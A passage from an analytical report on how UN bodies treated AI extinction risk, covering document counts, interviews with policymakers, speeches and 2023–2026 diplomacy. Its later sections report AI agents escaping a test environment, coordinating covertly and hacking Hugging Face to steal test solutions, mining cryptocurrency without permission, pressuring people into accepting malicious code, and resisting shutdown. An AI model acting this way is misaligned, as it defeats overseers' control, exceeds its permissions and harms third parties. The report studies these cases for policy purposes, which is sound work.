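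Defenders can reply that most of the argument does not depend on unusual values. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so even people who care nothing for future generations have a reason to prevent it. The Global Priorities Project also pointed to principles governments already accept that support concern for future generations. Sustainable development means meeting today's needs without harming later generations' ability to meet theirs, and nuclear waste regulators plan up to a million years ahead. UNESCO's member states endorsed the perpetuation of humankind in 1997, before the institute at Oxford existed.

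The objection about values is sound where the definition concerns lost potential but weak where it concerns death. Guterres mostly avoided it by writing, in the Charter's terms, about extinction, catastrophe and the interests of people not yet born. The objection about power is stronger against some of the academic proposals than against his. His platform would have had no authority over states, and he described it as a use of the Secretary-General's ability to call meetings.

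Governments had a similar worry. Several developing countries asked who would decide that a crisis had begun, and whether an automatic trigger would let the secretariat or the richest states act without their consent. Their suspicion did not depend on the academic criticism, and it did more to change the platform.

It is less clear that the objections hurt AI's chances in particular. Critics of the category wanted a broader range of people to decide which risks matter, and nobody knows how such a group would have ranked AI. Evidence from Geneva and UNESCO's drafting suggests that some Chinese officials and scientists might have ranked it fairly high.

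### What became of the proposals

When Guterres presented his agenda to the General Assembly, he said, "COVID-19 is a wake-up call — and we are oversleeping" (Guterres, in *Global Crisis Response 'Too Little, Too Late', Secretary-General Tells General Assembly*). He asked for a Summit of the Future to be held in September 2023, but governments agreed to hold it a year later. In March 2023 his office set out the details of his proposed emergency platform in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023).

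| Proposal of 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Emergency Platform | Governments asked the Secretary-General for procedures for "complex global shocks" instead |
| Global risk report every five years | The UN published the first in 2025 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Governments adopted it at the summit in September 2024 |
| New Scientific Advisory Board | Guterres appointed it in August 2023, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li among its members |

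At the summit, governments agreed on the Pact for the Future, which refers near its beginning to "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", though that sentence does not name AI. The category had moved from a staff report to a negotiated text in three years, which is quick by UN standards.

The platform was less successful. The pact leaves the Secretary-General to draw up procedures and present them to member states, but gives him no automatic trigger. In *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose earlier findings Guterres had supported, still wants a council of leaders on global threats or a platform that can mobilise quickly.

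The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024) gave AI more prominence than it had ever had in Guterres's agenda. The report draws on data that the UN collected in 2024 from governments, companies, academics and others. IISD summarizes the result in its title, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* adds that preparations for fast-moving frontier technologies are poor. The World Economic Forum's respondents had said much the same about AI governance in 2017 and 2022.

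Guterres promised to act immediately on one finding by creating a task team within the UN system on risks to the information ecosystem, chiefly false and misleading information. The UN's Department of Global Communications had already begun work on how such information affects the organisation's mandate.

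## What document counts and interviews show about officials' attention

The Secretary-General began using the term "existential risk" in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, but a phrase in a staff report is weak evidence of what officials were thinking about. Two studies from the same period tried to measure that more directly, one by searching UN documents and the other by interviewing people who work on technology policy. Both are small, but other organisations provide further evidence by counting the subjects governments raised in their speeches to the General Assembly.

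### Ninety-seven mentions

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, the UN's online collection of its documents and publications, for mentions of existential risks. They found 97, of which 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war.

The other 30 mentions cover every other danger, as well as existential risk as a general category. Boyd and Wilson call these mentions "scant" in their abstract and give no separate number for AI. Even if all 30 had been about AI, it would have come up less than half as often as nuclear war. An even split among the four threats they name in the abstract as needing action (AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions) would give AI seven or eight mentions and leave none for asteroids, pandemics or the general category, so the true figure is probably in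 single digits.

Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to these threats, and urged member states to press for action like that already under way on nuclear war and near-Earth objects. The work on near-Earth objects shows a weakness in their method, because a search for the language of existential risk could easily miss the 2013 resolution on asteroids, which is part of the UN's most successful work on such a risk. A low count is therefore good evidence that people at the UN rarely used this vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they neglected the dangers.

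Nuclear war has also been on the UN's agenda for much longer than AI risk. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy, whereas delegates in New York first heard Bostrom's argument about superintelligence in October 2015. Any collection of documents that goes back decades will therefore contain far more about nuclear war. A fairer test would compare the two over the same few years. Nuclear war would probably still come up more often, but by a smaller margin.

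A keyword search can also miss relevant passages and return irrelevant ones. Searching UNESCO's May 2020 draft recommendation for "existential" would miss paragraph 40, on "long-term AI", and return a passage on the environment. The same search term would return speeches that call climate change an existential threat to small island states. UNESCO also keeps its documents in its own library, so a search of the UN's library alone could miss them.

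Side events are another gap, because most leave no official record. UNICRI's account of the 2015 briefing omitted superintelligence, so a search of that account would not find the topic. The UN translates its main documents into six official languages, so language is a bigger problem for statements that delegations read out in their own language and publish late or never, such as the one in which China reportedly mentioned superintelligence in Geneva. The count also came out too early to include *Our Common Agenda*.

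These errors would have to be very large to change the result. There are fewer than ten known passages on advanced AI that such a search might have missed, including UNICRI's sentence to the chemical weapons delegates, its 2016 slide, China's working paper on unstoppable weapons and UNESCO's paragraph 40. Adding them all would roughly double a single-digit count and still leave nuclear war far ahead.

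### Sixteen interviews

A count of documents cannot explain why officials avoided a subject. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams, researchers at the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people whose jobs involved policy on AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the European Commission or the UN, and the rest worked for companies or civil society groups. Not all of them dealt with catastrophic risk directly.

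Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and organisations they approached directly, then followed referrals from participants, a method called snowball sampling. This gave them access to senior people who would probably have ignored a survey. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and ran from late 2019 into 2020, so some took place before the pandemic and others during it. The open questions covered each person's work, the dangers technology might pose over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments and others were handling those dangers, what stood in the way, and the role of democratic processes.

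The two researchers then read the transcripts and attached labels, or codes, to passages that expressed similar ideas. They had no hypothesis to test, and they revised the codes as they went and grouped them into larger themes. For instance, they placed "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", and "reactiveness" under "scepticism". Remarks about the "brand" of global catastrophic risk became part of a code on language, which was grouped under a theme about influence. This method is good at finding what kinds of opinion exist, but not how common they are, and the themes depend on the researchers' judgement.

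Four themes emerged from the interviews. The interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe (scepticism). They thought politics and money limited what anyone could do about it (realism), but that a skilled individual could make a difference (influence). Many had more hope for scientists, companies and funders than for governments (governance outside of government).

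The scepticism applied to AI as well as to disease. Someone who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be. In late 2019 a senior adviser on epidemics predicted that countries would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001. Covid-19 proved the adviser right within months. If the same pattern holds for AI, warnings will do little until a disaster has happened, which would be too late if the disaster were human extinction.

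### Incentives and mandates

An international civil servant with experience of high-level UN work said in an interview that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization "are not incentivised to look at risk". According to the interviewee, they respond to the mandates that member states give them, to the 24-hour news cycle, and to "nasty institutional competitors" in other UN agencies who might get a bigger budget or mandate. The interviewee also said that states undermine attempts to share decisions with companies and civil society, because states provide both the mandates and the money.

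UNICRI's history fits this account well. Its staff were free to discuss superintelligence, but donors paid for police training courses. However, the interviewee was talking about other organisations, and the study does not identify anyone as a UNICRI official, so the match is suggestive at best.

Other participants blamed short-termism on lack of time. One, who had moved from government research to civil society, compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. The difference between the two explanations matters because an overworked official may welcome a short, well-prepared proposal on a neglected risk, while an official whose budget depends on other subjects has a reason to put it aside.

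Nathan and Hyams think some risks drop off the agenda almost by accident, and that better institutions and persistent advocates could keep them on it without political conflict. Other obstacles, such as economic and military competition between states, are much harder to remove because powerful governments benefit from the status quo. AI faces both problems. A sentence about safety research needed only someone to defend it to get into UNESCO's text, but a limit on what AI companies may build would immediately run into the second kind of obstacle.

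The interviewees were also wary of sweeping plans. A UN policy lead on health security said that bureaucratic politics was about "turf battles" and that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. People busy with a specific problem tended to turn a question about future threats into one about what they could improve now. This is sensible in most jobs, but it works badly for a danger with no obvious first step.

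Nathan and Hyams note that new bodies such as commissions for future generations, the remedy philosophers of existential risk like best, did not come up naturally in the interviews. Guterres made future generations a main theme of his 2021 agenda, so on this point his report was closer to the academic literature than to the officials interviewed.

### "Too far out"

One interviewee had read theoretical work on the dangers of AGI and raised them with decision-makers. They warned that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that officials who work on reducing risk would see it as "too far out". The interviewee suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, a phrase borrowed from statistics, where the tail of a distribution contains the rare, extreme outcomes.

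This remark is the most quotable finding in the study but one of the weakest, because it is the opinion of someone who was already an advocate about how other people would react. Nathan and Hyams quote it without linking it to the UN or any other institution. They did not record a senior leader saying "this scares me", and a leader might have given a different reason, such as doubting that the risk was real.

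A second interviewee supports this to some extent. The former official who had compared lawmakers to single parents hoped that within three to five years people could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without being taken for "a doomsday prepper". Two of the sixteen interviewees reported that the vocabulary was embarrassing among officials, at least in Britain, the United States and NATO.

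Nathan and Hyams think familiar terms such as risk assessment and foresight are more likely to persuade officials, but that starker language may be better at getting the public's attention, and some reforms need public support. Milder language can also blur the message, as the talk of "trust" at the 2018 AI for Good summit did.

Small changes in wording can still have large effects. An interviewee who tries to influence legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of the US Congress that part of the subject deserved more attention, though the member did not much care about it. With the interviewee's help, the aide made a small change to the wording of a directive, and as a result the government was to spend a significant sum on relevant ethics research.

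The international civil servant added that an individual can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised". On that view, the best time to introduce extinction risk at the UN was around 2015 to 2018, before each body had settled on its own way of describing AI. Researchers did come to the UN in those years, but mostly without a text for anyone to adopt.

The study rightly does not claim that its results apply to policymakers in general. Its sample was only sixteen people, few of whom worked for the UN. People who know researchers on catastrophic risk, or who know someone who does, are also likely to be more worried about it than the average official, so the study probably exaggerates how dissatisfied officials were. The only national civil servants in the sample worked for British and American institutions, although many of the governments that decide the UN's agenda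 are in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### What leaders raised in their speeches

Every September, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers address the General Assembly in its General Debate, and they can talk about anything they like. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), a paper introducing a collection of these speeches, quotes a Finnish diplomat who called the debate "the one place where states can speak their mind". Governments also use the speeches to improve their image, but this does little to distort them as a measure of priorities, since a government that leaves out a subject neither cares about it enough to raise it nor thinks it will impress anyone.

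Natorski (2025) found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI came up only twice in the 2017 debate. In 2018, Digital Watch, a monitoring service for digital policy, counted eleven countries that mentioned it: Belgium, France, Malta, Mexico, Monaco, Namibia, Serbia, Singapore, Suriname, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. By comparison, about 158 speakers, roughly 80 per cent, mentioned the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, according to the United Nations' *73 PGAs Synopsis of the General Debate* (2018). That implies nearly 200 speakers in total, about one in eighteen of whom represented a country that mentioned AI.

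Most of what the eleven countries said fit the development framing. Namibia hoped that robotics and AI would create opportunities for young people, the United Kingdom was investing in AI to create jobs, and Malta compared people who fear new technology to those who once defended the horse and cart. France wanted rules that would reconcile AI with ethics, and Suriname rejected research on AI for war. Digital Watch wrote that the risks of "the uncontrolled growth of AI" featured highly that year, but the security concerns it then described were cybercrime, online arms sales, terrorism and election interference rather than extinction. The closest reference to catastrophe came from Estonia, which was not one of the eleven. Its president hoped that good international law on new technologies would help avoid "Armageddon scenarios".

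In the 2018 leaders' speeches, the United States did not mention digital issues, and China mentioned them only in connection with security and terrorism. This does not show that either government lacked interest in AI. Five months earlier, China had submitted its paper in Geneva on weapons that learn beyond human expectations. Leaders use these speeches to tell the whole world what their government wants to say in a few minutes, and they leave out most of what its specialists are saying in other meetings.

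AI did not become more prominent over the next few years. In 2019 it appeared mainly in remarks about work. Slovenia cited estimates that AI would do up to 80 per cent of all work, according to Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly’s 74th session* (2019). In 2020 leaders spoke almost entirely about Covid-19. In September 2022, 91 countries and the European Union discussed digital subjects, but only a few of them mentioned AI, according to Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023). The Philippines wanted legal rules to prevent the use of AI as a weapon, and Rwanda thought AI could help with peacebuilding and counter-terrorism.

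| General Debate | Speakers on digital subjects | Mentions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | AI came up twice |
| 2018 | 63 | 11 countries |
| 2022 | 92 | A few countries |
| 2023 | 94 | 39 speeches |

The last row comes from Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The figures are not strictly comparable across years because the counting methods changed and the later counts relied partly on software. Even so, the number of speakers on digital subjects nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while mentions of AI remained rare. Mentions of AI then rose sharply the following year, though the total number of speakers on digital subjects hardly changed.

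Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022) found that 47 countries, about a quarter of those that spoke, mentioned *Our Common Agenda* in their 2022 speeches, a year after it came out. They valued it mainly for its support for multilateralism and UN reform, and several small island states linked it to climate change. Among the G20 members, only Japan, South Africa and the European Union mentioned it. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, did not.

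A narrower count gives a very different impression of how often governments talked about dangerous machines. The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and meets a few weeks after the General Debate. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*, 35 states raised fully autonomous weapons there in 2013, 23 in 2014, 32 in 2015 and 36 in 2016. At least 34 had done so by 24 October 2017, with that year's session still under way. The campaign wants a ban, so it has an interest in showing that the subject is popular, but it published extracts from the 2017 statements, and its total includes opponents of a ban such as Russia.

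In the autumn of 2017, AI came up twice in the leaders' debate at the UN General Assembly, while at least 34 states discussed autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee. Their diplomats had a treaty process to comment on and a meeting in Geneva to prepare for. A few states went beyond weapons. Pakistan, for example, told the committee that developments in AI in general should not outpace the rules governing them. That remark could have opened a discussion of advanced AI, but the First Committee was not the forum for one.

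## Why extinction risk stayed marginal, and what 2023 shows about the causes

Five delegations mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2022. Four years later, 128 of 194 did, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Days before the 2026 session opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and inequality. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), he had discussed AI and extinction in separate passages.

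So whatever kept extinction risk marginal at the UN has weakened since 2022. This gives only limited help in choosing between explanations for the earlier neglect, because so much changed within a few months.

### Six possible obstacles

UN bodies work on what governments assign to them, and before 2025 governments had not assigned anyone the question of whether AI could escape human control. Each body took up the part of AI that matched its existing work, so UNICRI covered crime, UNESCO covered ethics and the Geneva group covered weapons.

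The need for great-power consent may also explain why extinction risk stayed marginal. Texts adopted by consensus contain only what the United States, China and Russia will all accept. The three were never likely to agree on a warning that AI, the most valuable new industry in two of those countries, might cause human extinction.

Or perhaps officials waited because no existing machine had shown the danger. Some governments said so. In October 2016 a White House committee wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing ones, such as poor security and loss of privacy, while funding research on the longer term. A month earlier, a panel of researchers convened by Stanford had found no cause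 for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

The people warning of extinction risk may also have put officials off, because they were few, mostly Western, and close to technology fortunes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) listed $10 million from Elon Musk to start the Future of Life Institute, $25 million from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin for the institute's AI safety programme, and $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI from Open Philanthropy, which a co-founder of Facebook had helped to set up. Not all of the $196 million went to work on existential risk. As evidence that few people share the outlook of the field's founders, the paper cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of the main transhumanist association, in which 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

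The remaining two obstacles concern what the experts did. Campaigners against the harms of existing AI may have competed with people worried about extinction, and those worried about extinction may have held back from asking governments for anything.

| Obstacle | What should have happened if it was the main one |
|---|---|
| Mandates | Extinction stays off the agenda until governments create a new body or widen an old one |
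| Great-power consent | Agreed wording comes and goes with the wishes of the strongest states, whatever the evidence |
| Lack of evidence | Attention jumps when AI visibly improves, and again after serious incidents |
| Messengers | Attention rises when more people, and different people, make the claim |
| Rivalry with present harms | One cause gains attention when the other loses it |
| Researchers' restraint | Attention rises once researchers speak plainly and ask for something |

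### Present harms against long-term risk

By 2016 there was a public dispute over whether to focus on AI's existential risks or its present harms. That June Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in The New York Times that hand-wringing about an existential threat distracted people from what AI was already doing. She cited software used in American courts that wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. In October Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo repeated the argument in the journal Nature. They worried that researchers preoccupied with future AI would neglect the systems already in use, and they called for research on how those systems affected people.

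This argument was partly about limited attention and partly about who gets to define danger. Crawford's article was titled *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. People already harmed by bad software were mostly poorer and less white than people who worried about superintelligence, so a wealthy man's fear of the future looked like a way of ignoring them.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh directed the two Cambridge centres that ran the "trust" track at the 2018 AI for Good summit. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a short comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, they argued that the split between the near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Their main reason was path dependence. Later decisions, they wrote, "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). For instance, a government that buys software nobody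 can inspect will find it harder to insist on inspection when the software is more powerful.

The advice was good, but almost nobody followed it in 2023. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models that March, four researchers on present harms, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, replied that harm comes from what people and companies do, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides this. In June the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* called existential risk a "fearmongering" narrative. It suggested that this narrative was a distraction convenient for technology firms, because the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investors and makes regulation look hopeless. A week later The Washington Post quoted critics who thought claims of existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research".

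Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thought Nature's editorial was close to reckless. Price didn't claim to know whether AI would cause a catastrophe, but argued that dismissing the risk requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously, because a mistaken warning wastes some effort while a mistaken dismissal could lead to extinction. Price thought Nature's editors could not have had such a case, since leading computer scientists were on both sides of the question.

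Price's argument works against people who dismiss the risk, but it is weaker against Crawford's original point, which was about priorities and did not depend on the risk being zero. Answering Crawford requires showing that both causes can get attention at once, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh believed.

It is doubtful that any of this affected diplomats much before 2023. UN records from those years show many experts on rights and bias, but no sign that any of them argued for leaving extinction out of a UN text. At UNESCO, the experts included both kinds of concern in the same draft.

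### Researchers who kept their voices down

There is better evidence that risk researchers silenced themselves. Their theory gave them a reason to be careful with governments. Bostrom had argued that a project far enough ahead could shape the future alone, and a defence ministry might read that as a recommendation rather than a warning. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

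In a 2018 conference paper, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an "AI race" could do damage even if no race existed, because it would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. Cremer and Kemp went further and asked whether studying existential risk could itself create new dangers.

Fear of looking foolish also helped keep extinction risk marginal. The Oxford researchers who launched a diplomats' report on existential risk in 2017 left AI out of the announcement, and an adviser interviewed in 2020 recommended giving the subject a duller name.

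Many people also believed that asking governments to slow AI down was pointless or harmful. On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom considered trying to stop anyone from building it, and examined their reasons: that nobody could coordinate a slowdown, that less careful developers would take the lead, and that trying would antagonise the AI researchers whose help they needed. Grace found most of these reasons weaker than their popularity suggested.

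Although researchers were restrained in what they requested, they had raised the risk with officials. Bostrom and Russell had both put the argument to UN audiences, and Kemp and colleagues had asked, without success, for a standing panel to assess AI. Officials had heard enough to act if they had wanted to.

### Eight months, from ChatGPT to the Security Council

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its predecessor GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 and had no noticeable effect on the General Debate, but any ambassador could use ChatGPT on a phone to draft a speech.

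In a letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

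Guterres responded within two weeks, telling reporters on 12 June that the loudest alarm was coming from the people who had designed the technology and that the world had to take them seriously. He favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, after Britain, which held the presidency that month, put the subject on the programme. Guterres told the members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The two outside briefers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, the most likely author of the sentence on long-term AI that UNESCO's experts had dropped in 2020. Zeng told the Council that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades.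 China's ambassador did not want the technology to become a "runaway wild horse". Russia's delegate doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion.

In October Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which he had first proposed in 2017. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety* (Gerundino, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven main recommendations, including an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The body's members decided against a new agency for the time being, but added that states might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

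The agreed text that went furthest on extinction concerns came from outside the UN. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. The British hosts had named misuse and loss of control as their two concerns. Britain, which chose whom to invite, secured the declaration in a few months, after six years of AI diplomacy in Geneva and New York had produced nothing comparable.

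### What governments have agreed at the UN

At the UN itself the wording has moved much less.

| Date | Text | How it passed | Closest it comes to the extinction framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, led by the United States | No vote | Badly designed or misused AI could hold back the Sustainable Development Goals |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, led by China | No vote | None; the concern is unequal access |
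| September 2024 | Pact for the Future | No vote | "Catastrophic and existential risks", not linked to AI |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, annexed to the Pact | No vote | "New risks for humanity" from emerging technologies, some not yet fully known |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | Risks of non-military AI, in general terms |
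| November 2026 | Committee draft on AI governance, proposed by Russia | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | The UN's role in hosting talks on non-military AI |

None of these texts connects AI with human extinction. The Compact comes closest, since it calls for human oversight of technology in the same passage that mentions "new risks for humanity", which could be read as implying a link. The American and Chinese resolutions were mainly about development, so the framing that dominated before 2023 still dominated the first texts governments negotiated afterwards.

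The 2026 vote shows how little countries agree even on procedure. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union both objected. China, India, Brazil and Egypt were among the 79 in favour, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту* from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. A European government that wants the UN to address dangerous AI might reasonably not want it to do so through a resolution from those sponsors.

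On the four-stage scale, AI as an extinction risk has been "written" at the UN many times since 2023 but has still not reached "agreed". Oddly, a weaker version has reached "mandated", because the panel's task covers AI risks in general and its members have chosen to study loss of control.

### The panel and the summer of 2026

The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve as individuals. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel, and Gill, who once chaired the weapons talks, coordinates its secretariat. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that members cannot tell governments what to do and must keep to non-military AI, but that the UN cannot review or approve their findings. UNESCO's experts did not have that protection,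 because their text went on to governments.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's scientists will lose credibility if they listen too closely to governments and lose their audience if they ignore them.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It found no scientific guarantee that people would keep control of AI and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the news site Rudaw. Bengio said that science could not rule out "catastrophic harm" from AI itself or from malicious users (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). UN News opened its preview of the Dialogue with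 the same phrase (republished as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). Guterres said at the report's launch that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

Later that month, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hard cybersecurity problems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents got out of their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gerundino and colleagues say the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, but the attack was a way to get a good score, and Bostrom's paperclip machine follows the same reasoning.

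Other cases that year were similar. In March, an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba started mining cryptocurrency without permission. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that models it was testing had invented online identities to pressure the volunteers behind a real software project into accepting malicious code.

In its 21 September brief on the OpenAI incident, the panel identified three conditions for loss of control: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that researchers had long warned about this combination and that it had now occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable.

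Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) promptly revived the old dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accusing the panel of turning a company's negligence into a technical mystery. They asked why it had chosen to study this incident first and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They preferred to use ordinary corporate liability, which courts already understand. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body, so the dispute was between people the UN had chosen to advise it.

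Tucker and colleagues have a point about who was responsible, and the panel partly agrees, since it called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The two sides are closer than the article suggests. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). They differ mainly over whether a company that took every reasonable precaution would be safe. Tucker and colleagues write as if it mostly would be. The panel thinks current training methods can give agents goals of their own, in which case a careful company could have the same accident later.

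### Great powers at the Council table

France convened that Council meeting on 23 September 2026, and it was the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI and the loss of human control over it. The Council had held a debate on AI a year earlier, with a much looser agenda. Britain told members at that debate that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (UK government, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*), a claim no permanent member would have made in 2015. Bengio warned of both misuse and misaligned systems (United Nations record). But delegations raised so many subjects, from cyberattacks to peacekeeping, that the Stimson Center, an American think tank, advised the Council to narrow its focus. The day after the debate, Guterres spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

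In 2026 the briefers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting took place amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. Altman thought companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. He and Bengio asked for a shared way to report AI incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then working on ways for states to check what the most advanced systems can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

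The permanent members agreed on little. France wanted common rules within the UN. China's ambassador gave equal weight to development and security. Russia's delegate supported human control over AI but thought each state should decide what that required. He also wanted any dialogue to be between governments and run by consensus. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. These positions come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency. Kratsios also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

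Around the same time, the United States and China made a narrow deal of their own on AI incidents, outside the UN.

### Which obstacles mattered

The lack of a mandate is a weak explanation for the early neglect. The Security Council discussed AI in July 2023 without new authority, because its members decided that "international peace and security" covered the subject. That phrase was already in the Charter when Bostrom spoke in 2015. Governments created a body with a suitable task only in 2025, after two years of attention.

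Mandates still influence how officials present the danger. France justified the 2026 meeting by pointing out that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. That is an argument about misuse, although the meeting was on loss of control, and it resembles UNICRI's drone example from 2015. The panel may not study military AI and the Geneva talks cover only weapons, so no one at the UN is responsible for studying what happens if an army puts a misaligned general-purpose system in charge of something other than a weapon.

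The lack of evidence explains the timing well, except that attention to extinction rose in 2023, about three years before a machine showed the danger in the Hugging Face incident. ChatGPT showed how fast AI was progressing, because a general-purpose system could already do things that most people had expected to take decades, but it had not resisted anyone or escaped. Attention rose because of that speed and because of what experts said.

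Experts had warned of the risk before, though. Hawking, Musk and Russell were very famous, and in 2014 and 2015 they won headlines and a few side events. Fame was evidently not enough without a visible change in the technology. Several of the people who gave the warnings in 2023 had also built the systems. In 2026 the Council heard the claim from the heads of two of the richest AI companies in the world, and Bengio had to spend part of a short speech assuring members that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Governments listen despite this suspicion, which counts against the idea that links to technology wealth had discredited the claim. The messengers also became less Western, with Zeng in 2023 and a panel from every region in 2026, but by then the Council and the Secretary-General were already interested.

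Competition with concern about AI's present harms explains very little of why extinction risk stayed marginal. The two camps argued most fiercely in 2023, the year both issues received more official attention than ever. If the issues had been competing for a fixed amount of attention, one should have received less.

The effect of researchers' restraint is harder to judge, because they abandoned it just as the other conditions changed. In 2019, Kemp and colleagues asked for a panel to assess AI, and governments created something close to it in 2025. The idea's later success suggests that the 2019 request failed because it lacked a willing audience.

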